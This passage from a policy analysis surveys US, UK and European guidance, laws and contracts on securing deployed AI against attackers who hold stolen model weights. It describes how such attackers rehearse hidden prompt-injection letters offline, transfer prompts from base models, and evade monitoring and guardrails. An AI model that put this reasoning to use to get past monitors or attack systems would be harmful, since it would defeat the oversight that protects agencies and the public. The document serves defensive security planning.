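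The same text gives more useful advice on networks, where the agencies recommend a "zero trust" approach, which means assuming that a breach is inevitable or has already happened. If deployers extended this assumption to the model, they would be planning for an attacker who has its weights, but the agencies do not suggest this. Their follow-up, *AI Data Security* (2025), focuses on the data that organisations use to train and run AI. The Defense Department's own *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) helps its programmes adapt the department's existing risk process to AI.

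The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lists minimising an adversary's knowledge as one of its *Machine Learning Principles*, first published in 2022. Organisations often have good reasons to publish details of their systems, and the NCSC wants them to weigh those reasons against how much the details would help attackers. Following this principle reduces what attackers know, but organisations can't use it to work out how much attackers already know.

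The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Under the code, developers and operators of AI systems should model threats, including attacks specific to AI such as data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct training data. Operators should also have plans for restoring a known good state. As with the Cyber AI Profile, this doesn't undo the theft of a model, because the thief also has any earlier state the operator could restore.

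*Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2025), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its French counterpart ANSSI, applies zero trust to the whole application built around a language model, so that no component is trusted by default. Its measures include restricting inputs and outputs and running parts of the system in isolation. For the ministry, this is close to the taxonomy's advice to expect malicious output.

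### The answers side by side

| Text | Date and legal force | Levels or ATLAS | What to assume about the attacker | Before or after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues | March 2025, voluntary | Defines the levels | No set level, but expect malicious output | Both |
| Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues | December 2025, voluntary, preliminary draft | Cites both schemes | No set level | Mostly before. Recovery advice suits altered models |
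| Overlay outline by NIST | January 2026, discussion draft | Uses the taxonomy's attack identifiers | No set level | Mostly before. Some proposed controls help after |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | April 2024, advisory | Cites ATLAS | Use the developer's threat model, and assume a breached network | Before, for the weights |
| NCSC principles | 2022, later revised, advisory | Treat knowledge as something to minimise | Left to the organisation | Mostly before |
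| UK code and ETSI standard | 2025 onwards, voluntary | Name types of attack | Left to developers and operators | Before, plus restoring a good state |
| BSI and ANSSI principles | August 2025, advisory | Use zero trust instead | Trust no component by default | Both |

None of these texts specifies how much knowledge deployers should assume an attacker has. The taxonomy's design advice and the Franco-German principles offer the best preparation for an attacker who has the model's weights, because both advise deployers to distrust the model whatever the attacker knows.

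General guidance could set a default assumption about attacker knowledge, even if no single level suits both a town library's chatbot and a border agency's face recognition system, which have different enemies. An agency that uses an open-weight model could assume that attackers have the base weights. An agency that uses a closed model could assume that, for its most sensitive uses, attackers have the weights, and that for other uses they have a good related model. Neither rule requires intelligence about particular adversaries.

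### Why the advice is mostly about prevention

Deployers often have no model weights to protect. If an agency calls a hosted model over the internet, the weights are on the developer's machines, and whether a foreign service can steal them depends on the developer's security. Advice on preventing theft should therefore go to the developer, and NIST gives developers a separate overlay. It plans to base the overlay partly on SP 800-218A, an earlier guide to secure software development that identifies the security-critical parts of a model and good ways to secure them.

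The guidance lists what the developer should do to keep the weights safe, but not what the ministry deploying the model should do if the developer fails.

The structure of security frameworks reinforces this. They have organisations list what they own, protect it, watch for trouble and restore what they lose. A deployer may list a hosted model as a service from a supplier, but the weights are not among its assets. An organisation can restore a deleted file or replace a stolen password, but it cannot make stolen weights secret again. Whoever holds the weights therefore has good reason to spend heavily on prevention.

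A deployer also needs somebody to tell it about the theft. Suppose the developer discovers in March that a foreign service took the base model in January. The ministry could respond by sending more letters to clerks for a while, asking its supplier to change the filter and testing the assistant against an attacker who has the base model. It can do none of this if the developer keeps the theft private. In November 2026 NIST listed updating its incident response guidelines and clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) does not address the problem, because it covers incidents in which AI agents take uninstructed actions and so excludes anything an adversary directs.

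### A proof about guardrails, and the attacker it assumes

NIST has also begun to argue that no defence built on fixed rules can be complete. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of axioms can settle every mathematical question without contradiction. It uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which shows that any program for checking statements cannot verify at least one true statement.

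In the adaptation, an AI system's guardrails take the place of the checker. For any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt gets past them. The defender can add a rule to stop that prompt, but the result is another finite set of guardrails, so the theorem still applies.

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced the paper's publication in a journal and presented the paper as support for a "continuous-monitor-and-update" approach. The announcement describes attackers who adapt their prompts and have limited resources, but it doesn't mention their knowledge or model weights. The paper's proof shows that a successful prompt exists but not how to find one, so it applies whether or not the attacker has the weights.

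Attacker knowledge matters when defenders act on the proof. Vassilev's goal is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. An attacker with a copy of the model needs fewer resources for that search and can run it without the defender seeing it. NIST reports Vassilev's observation that new exploits for conventional software have often required resources on the scale of a nation state. The ministry's adversary, a foreign intelligence service, has resources on that scale.

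Vassilev recommends constantly red-teaming, continuously updating guardrails, and planning to limit damage and recover quickly when an exploit succeeds. An attacker who has the model's weights affects each of these differently.

Red teams are supposed to find dangerous prompts before attackers do. If attackers have a copy of the model and the red team can only query it through an account, the attackers will probably find those prompts first.

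Updates help more when more of the defence lies outside the weights. Vassilev distinguishes guardrails that run as separate programs alongside a model from those built into the model, such as alignment tuning. The thief does not have the separate programs, so changing them can defeat an attack that worked on the stolen copy. Further tuning helps less because the stolen copy remains closely related to the ministry's updated model, and Tan and colleagues found that prompts prepared on a base model often still worked after fine-tuning. Updates also never reach the stolen copy, so the developer's improved guardrails cannot stop the thief from using it for help with malware.

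Limiting the damage works as well as before, and it is the part of the programme that a deployer can carry out without the developer's cooperation. The ministry could, for example, keep letters in a recoverable queue for a month and have a clerk check a random sample of those the assistant marked as routine.

Monitoring, which gives the approach its name, is the part that an attacker who has the model's weights evades most completely. The ministry can watch its own assistant, but the attacker's thousands of failed attempts happen on somebody else's computer. NIST notes that after hackers exploit a flaw in one company's system, somebody usually soon exploits the same flaw in another system. An agency could therefore ask its supplier to report attacks on other customers who use the same base model.

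### How far to rely on secrecy

Kerckhoffs argued that a defence should not depend on the enemy's ignorance of the system. The NCSC still advises organisations to minimise what adversaries know, and NIST wants to stop information about models from leaking. Both positions are defensible because an organisation can keep a secret without relying on it for security.

Some of the evidence for secrecy comes from experiments. Attackers using the same method did worse without the fine-tuned weights in tests by Tan and colleagues, and worse without the details of the MELON defence in tests by Nasr and colleagues. Secrecy also forces attackers to do things that defenders may notice, such as sending queries or breaking into a network. Vassilev's proof also supports secrecy, perhaps unintentionally. If no set of guardrails can ever be complete, defenders have to make it harder to find a way through,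 and withholding information from attackers does that.

The experiments also support the case against relying on secrecy, since attacks in both studies still succeeded about three-quarters of the time without the secret information. Secrecy is weakest for weights, because a developer cannot easily replace them and a deployer may never learn that they have leaked.

Secrecy also harms defenders. Participants in the working sessions on the Cyber AI Profile asked for more transparency in the supply chain and wanted to understand how third-party tools were trained, according to NIST's slides. Megas and colleagues want organisations to tell users about a system's known limitations. If a supplier refuses to describe the ministry's input filter in case attackers find out, the ministry cannot write a proper threat model. The foreign service may learn about the filter anyway, for instance by hiring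 one of the supplier's former engineers.

Kerckhoffs's test of whether a secret is easy to replace helps to decide what is worth hiding. The ministry can easily replace its filter rules and sorting prompt, so it can keep them confidential, change them on a schedule and change them at once after a leak. The fine-tuned weights are hard to replace, so the ministry should guard them and design the rest of the system as if they were public. The ministry can easily leave the base model's name off its website, though procurement records may well reveal it.

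The ministry can also use the two teams of testers described earlier to measure how much it depends on secrecy. Suppose each team sends 100 letters. The team with only the base model gets 3 past the assistant and the clerks, and the team that also has the fine-tuned weights, the prompt and the filter gets 40 past them. Secrecy would then be stopping 37 of every 100 letters, and a single leak could remove that protection at once. If the second team got only 5 through, the ministry could still keep its secrets, but a leak would do much less harm.

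## Evidence of what agencies do in contracts, tests and audits

An agency that ran the two-team test would have a result on file, and an auditor could ask to see it. Guidance records what officials recommend, but contracts, test reports and audits are better evidence of what agencies do. An agency can use the NIST and ATLAS distinctions to four degrees:

- Named: its security plan uses levels of attacker knowledge, such as white-box, or lists full access to the model as a threat.
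- Assumed: it states which level it assumes for a particular system, for example that the adversary has the base model's weights but not the system prompt.
- Required: a law, rule or contract obliges somebody to protect the system against an attacker at that level.
- Tested: testers attack the system with that level of knowledge, and the result changes a decision, such as whether to deploy it.

Agencies need not take these steps in order. Congress can require protection that no security plan mentions, and a helpful supplier might give testers the model's weights even if nobody has written down an assumption about what attackers know.

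"Required" is the easiest grade to give by mistake. A duty to protect model weights from theft only partly meets it, because that protection does not help a system withstand an attacker who already has the weights.

### A Pentagon guide that lists full model access

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the administration now calls the Department of War, has published a good deal about how it buys and tests AI. Its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, issued in July 2025, fits AI into the process that every DoD system must complete before it goes into operation. An authorizing official reviews the evidence on a system's security and decides whether it may run. An AI model's assessment goes into the file for the computers and software that host it, and the model does not get a separate authorization.

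DoD says in the guide that it "heavily relies on ATLAS". The guide's table of threats to deployed systems has 23 entries, many of which have the names of ATLAS techniques, such as Train Proxy Model, Verify Attack and Full Model Access. An official who works through the table will therefore read about an attacker who holds the model's weights. This is good evidence that the attacker is "named", at least at the department level.

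DoD gives the same mitigation for all 23 threats. It tells organisations to secure the system's operating environment with configuration control, identification requirements, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. These measures make sense against a weak login or an attacker who floods the system with requests. Most of them protect against full model access only until the adversary has a copy of the model. Contingency planning could help after that, if the plans cover a leak.

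DoD also recommends controls from the federal catalogue. For AI development, these include penetration testing of the infrastructure and the model, and threat modelling by the developer. The tables give only the names of the controls, so an assessor who sees that a team has done penetration testing cannot tell from that alone whether the testers had the model's weights.

The guide doesn't cite NIST's taxonomy, although the March 2025 edition was four months old when the guide came out and DoD cites several other NIST publications. DoD seems to have taken its list of threats from MITRE without adopting NIST's levels of attacker knowledge.

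Suppose a Pentagon mail office ran an assistant like the ministry's. Following the guide, its security team would copy Full Model Access into the risk register, check access controls and encryption on the office's own servers, and record the results. The team would also have to consider the model's developer, because DoD wants suppliers held to the same security standards as the organisation that uses the system. The authorizing official could then sign, and everyone would have done their job without asking what happens if a foreign intelligence service copied the base model last year.

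A test could change the authorization decision. If scans find a serious flaw in the software around the model and the team cannot fix it before deployment, the official must either refuse authorization or justify the risk in writing. The same procedure could apply to a hidden instruction that testers had perfected on a copy of the model. Evidence of such testing would be in the authorization files, and DoD has an obvious reason to keep descriptions of unfixed flaws private.

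The guide gives no indication of how many programmes use it this way. DoD lets each organisation choose which of the listed measures to apply and set its own risk tolerance. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already running, but DoD expects organisations to use it in their annual reviews.

### What Congress ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets much of the Pentagon's policy. The fiscal 2026 version became law on 18 December 2025, and two of its sections are the most relevant to attackers who have a model.

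*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering, data leakage, supply chain attacks, model extraction and "model serialization attacks", in which an attacker hides malicious code in a saved model file. Like the Cyber AI Profile's list, this is a list of kinds of attack. Model extraction comes closest to covering attacker knowledge, because attackers use it to learn about a model.

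Section 1512 also calls for testing and auditing standards that ensure resilience against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", terms that don't cover merely copying a model. Congress requires the department to adopt "industry-recognized frameworks", which could include ATLAS, but it doesn't name any.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), Congress ordered a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the Defense Department acquires. It defined the technology to include "numerical parameters (including model weights)" and listed theft and tampering as separate risks, much as Vassilev and colleagues separate knowing a model's parameters from controlling them.

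The framework must make security proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of the technology "being stolen or tampered with". To apply that rule, someone has to estimate what a thief would gain. An official could count only the lost technology, or could also count the thief's new ability to fool the department's own copy. Counting that ability would be a step towards planning for an attacker who has the model's weights.

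However, Congress also wants the framework to prioritise the most capable systems, those of greatest interest to hackers. A small image classifier on a surveillance drone might rank low by that measure, yet an enemy with its weights could work out how to hide a tank from it.

Section 1513 is the strongest evidence of a requirement, because it obliges the department to set security rules for its contractors. Those rules must cover preventing theft and tampering, monitoring, and incident reporting, but Congress did not require systems to withstand an attacker who has already stolen the weights.

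The duty has also been slow to reach contracts. Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress update to Congress within 180 days. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that contractors would have to comply once the department had developed the framework and added it to its procurement rules and its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme that checks contractors' security. The Pentagon later halted the next phase of its compliance programme, probably in part because contractors had difficulty meeting the existing standards, according to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*. The halt doesn't cancel Section 1513, because Congress also told the Secretary to amend the procurement rules or take similar action. But it suggests that adding AI requirements will be hard when contractors are struggling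 with the existing ones.

The 2026 act has nearly two dozen provisions on AI, by the count of Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, three commentators on AI law. Some of the others come near the subject:

- Section 1533 orders a standard way of assessing the AI models that the department uses. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2027 as the deadline and lists testing procedures and security requirements among the contents. This may be the best remaining place for a rule on how much testers should know.
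- Section 1532 bans systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and names the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The ban depends on who made or controls a model. An American open-weight model would pass, even though all four governments can download it.
- Section 6601 asks the NSA's AI Security Center for guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states, according to a summary in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. So Congress does have weight thieves in mind, and again the task is to keep them out.
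- Section 6602 tells intelligence agencies to evaluate the AI they use. Tech Policy Press, in *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, quotes the qualities they must track, which run from efficacy and fairness to lawfulness and trustworthiness. Security against an informed attacker would have to come under "safety" or "trustworthiness".

### What contracts protect

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from. In February 2026 it drafted a clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that contracting officers would have had to put into every contract for AI capabilities. The final version is meant to safeguard government data inside systems built on large language models, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA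 issued it as a deviation from the existing rules so that agencies could use it before the formal rulemaking, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

The clause covers chatbots, agents and document tools that handle government data. A contractor must pass the terms down to subcontractors who design, develop, deploy or run the model, and must report a material violation within 72 hours. If a thief copied a base model from its developer without accessing any government data, the contractor might reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. An agency that pays for fine-tuning should also settle whether the resulting weights count as its data, since they carry traces of its files.

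One of the new definitions, "Government Usage Context", protects information that an attacker who has the model's weights still needs. It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works, including its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods. For the ministry, these would include logs of the letters its assistant sorts. The foreign service has the base model, but without the logs it has to practise on invented letters instead of real ones.

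GSA also defines two kinds of open model, which differ on the same point as NIST's definitions of a white-box attacker. An Open-Weight Model has public parameters, but its training code and data are not public. A Fully Open Model also has public training code and data, so somebody who downloads it comes close to being a white-box attacker under any of NIST's definitions.

According to Wiley, GSA's requirements for open models concern origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. Wiley's account does not suggest that GSA distinguished between the two kinds of model with attackers in mind. Still, a contracting officer already has to know which kind a supplier is offering, and GSA could add one sentence requiring suppliers of either kind to assume that adversaries have the base weights.

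The Pentagon's contracts are larger and their terms less public. In 2025 DoD signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The bill, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the department who has access to their model weights and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate. They would also have to report the theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it and a material vulnerability within seven days.

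The bill would partly solve the problem of a developer discovering in March that its model was stolen in January. The Pentagon would know within three days of the discovery, but the thief would still have had two months to practise. A civilian ministry or state benefits office using the same model would not find out under the bill unless somebody told it.

Banks says the bill would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs", which implies that the department cannot count on hearing about a theft today, though individual contracts may contain a duty to report that the senators don't mention. Two other proposals suggest the same gap. S.4656, a Senate bill, would define the theft or unauthorized acquisition of model weights as a "covered incident", and the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 act has a section on AI incident and vulnerability reporting. These proposals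 would give the department the information it needs to plan for an attacker who has the weights, but would not require it to plan.

The Pentagon can change its buying instructions without a new law from Congress. In October 2026, its head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders a memo on how to buy AI in line with President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A similar memo could tell them to ask suppliers to report stolen model weights.

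### What the testers have

In its guidebook on developmental testing, which takes place while a system is still being built, DoD (2025) warns that a machine learning system's average performance may reveal little about its failures. Traditional testers try a planned set of conditions and assume that behaviour changes smoothly between them. That works for aircraft because their performance shifts abruptly only at well-understood points, such as near the speed of sound. For most AI systems, no theory predicts where the abrupt changes are, so ordinary tests can miss the worst behaviour.

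The guidebook therefore recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, it suggests sequential red-teaming, in which testers use the result of each attempt to choose the next input, and formal methods that calculate a bound on a trained model's errors.

Testers can search for failures through queries alone, but they generally need the weights to calculate a bound. In the benefits classifier described earlier, a claimant who changes each value by at most 0.1 can lower the score by no more than 0.35. A tester with the weights therefore knows, without submitting any claims, that a claim scoring 0.4 will go to an investigator whatever the claimant does within that limit. A tester who can only send queries could try hundreds of altered claims and still not be certain, unless they first recovered the weights, which is not feasible for a large neural network.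 Bounds for such networks are also much harder to compute and often too loose to be useful.

A programme that followed the advice on formal methods would thus give its testers the weights, but for the sake of reliability. For AI-specific cyber risks, the guidebook refers readers to Version 3.0 of DoD's cyber testing guidebook, which had not yet been published. The tailoring guide dates that version to June 2025 and notes that readers need a DoD smart card to open it. If DoD has a rule about how much its testers should know, this document, which the public cannot read, is a likely place for it.

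The department does have suitable tools. DoD's slides *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) list IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences, and Armory, a testbed for running them at scale. DoD Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024), which took effect in December 2024, sets binding procedures for testing AI under operational conditions. For autonomous weapons, reviewers must check before formal development that the test plans cover realistic conditions, "including possible adversarial action". That phrase would cover both an enemy who has captured a drone and copied its model and one who only jams its radio.

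The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of major weapons independently of their developers and reports to Congress each year. In the test resources chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office makes detailed requests for realistic stand-ins for the enemy, such as aerial targets that dive like particular anti-ship missiles, a mobile target that behaves like a diesel-electric submarine, and more varied radar jammers. For cyber testing, it requests threat surrogates, more red teams, and testers who know more about AI-based attack and defence.

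The chapter describes no stand-in for an adversary with a copy of a deployed model. Such a stand-in would cost much less than a submarine, because the testers would need only the model's files, some computers and a few weeks to rehearse. Getting the files from a commercial developer may be the harder part.

This section would include evaluations by NIST's AI centre or the UK's AI Security Institute only if they tested a system that an agency runs. Testing whether a new commercial model would help someone build a weapon is valuable, and the evaluators may even have the model's weights, but it doesn't show how a ministry's AI assistant would handle a letter written to attack it.

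The most direct official statement about testing deployed systems comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. In fiscal 2025 it announced SABER, a project to build a team that can attack battlefield AI. According to Military Aerospace's *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence*, DARPA officials warned that no known reported ecosystem assessed deployed military AI for vulnerabilities to such attacks under operational conditions, and that the attacks known from theory had not been demonstrated in operational settings. DARPA had a reason to stress the gap, since it was proposing to fill it, and "known reported" leaves room for secret work, but the agency is much better placed than an outsider to hear about such work. DARPA also made a related request for assessment tools covering white, grey,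 black and hidden box access, but that is research rather than planning for a deployed system.

### Where the testers and auditors disagree with the policy

In the tailoring guide, DoD requires rigorous testing of every model after its developers have hardened it, and asserts that securing the operating environment adequately mitigates the threat of someone copying the system. But the department's own testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI, according to their office's previous annual report, as described in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025).

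A year later the office wrote that it planned to study the effects of recent cuts to the testing workforce. DOT&E also listed skills in data analytics and software integration that testers still needed to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems. The two positions are compatible in principle, since one describes what teams must do and the other whether there are enough people to do it. The testers' account deserves more weight as evidence of practice because they see the tests, though they also have an interest in asking for a larger budget.

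The department's inspector general found problems at a more basic level. According to a headline about the audit in PubKGroup's *JAIC Has More Work To Do in Developing Artificial Intelligence Standards*, components and contractors "must implement security controls around artificial intelligence". DoD folded JAIC, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, into a new office in 2022, so the finding is several years old and some of those controls may have improved. In the earlier formula for an attacker's chance of success, q stood for the chance that the adversary has a model to practise on. Weak controls at a contractor raise q for every system that uses the contractor's model, even if nobody has estimated it.

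In Section 1512, Congress ordered a comprehensive review of the department's AI security practices, with a report due by 31 August 2026. The report must assess current practices, identify gaps, and evaluate how well the department's policies align with industry frameworks, so it should give a much better answer on whether programmes use ATLAS as more than a list of threats. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner commentary published three weeks before the deadline, argued that the findings could matter far beyond the Pentagon. The findings go to the armed services committees of the House and Senate, and the law does not require anyone to publish them.

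An auditor of civilian systems could start with the inventories in which federal agencies list their uses of AI. An inventory is unlikely to contain a threat model, but it identifies the systems that make decisions about people. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could pick 20 of the riskiest entries and ask each agency for the document stating what the agency assumes attackers know.

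### Grading the evidence

| Evidence | Date and force | Grade | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD tailoring guide | July 2025, optional in detail | Named | Lists full model access as a threat, but for no particular system |
| Section 1512 | December 2025, law | None of the four | Lists attacks, including extraction, without attacker knowledge |
| Section 1513 | December 2025, law | Required, in part | Covers theft and tampering, not what follows a theft |
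| GSA clause | October 2026, contract term | Required, in part | Protects government data, including usage records |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | October 2026, proposed | None yet | Would require notice of stolen weights |
| Guidebook on developmental testing | February 2025, guidance | None of the four | Recommends worst-case tests without a level of knowledge |
| Test-resources chapter by DOT&E | March 2026, report to Congress | None of the four | Asks for better red teams, with no mention of weights |

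The table has no entries for "assumed" or "tested" because none of these documents states what the attacker of a particular system knows, or describes a test in which the testers had the weights and an official changed a decision because of the result. The two entries for "required" are partial because they oblige somebody to keep things from an attacker but don't describe an attacker who has them.

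### What secrecy can explain

Threat models for military and intelligence systems are usually classified, because a public list of the attacks that a missile-warning system might not withstand, for example, would help an enemy. The absence of published examples is therefore weak evidence about these systems.

Let r be the chance that an agency's planning, if it exists, leaves a public trace. Finding no trace multiplies the odds that planning exists by 1 − r. For a classified system r might be 0.1, and finding no trace would lower a 50% probability of planning only to about 47%. For a civilian benefits system that publishes its procurement documents, r might be 0.8, and a thorough search that found nothing would lower the same 50% to about 17%. The values of r are guesses, but finding no trace is weaker evidence of no planning when the system is classified.

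An agency has good reason to withhold test results, because they expose particular weaknesses, but it has less reason to withhold a general assumption about what attackers know, which reveals very little. If the ministry announced that it designs its assistant as though foreign services had the base model, those services would learn nothing they could use, as Kerckhoffs's principle implies.

A security officer who wanted to know whether an agency plans for weight holders could look for several documents:

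- a sentence in the system's security plan saying which model files the adversary has, and which parts of the system it does not know;
- a test brief listing what the testers received, such as the fine-tuned weights or only an account;
- a contract term that gives the agency a deadline for hearing about stolen weights, and a named person to hear it;
- a plan for replacing a model whose weights have leaked, with a substitute already chosen.

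The replacement plan is probably the strongest evidence, because an agency has little reason to do the work of writing one unless it takes the possibility seriously. The substitute should come from a different family of models, to limit the transfer attacks that Tan and colleagues studied. Someone has to test it on the agency's own tasks beforehand, estimate how long the switch will take, and decide who does the work in the meantime. At the ministry, clerks might sort the post by hand for the two weeks it takes to bring in the new model.
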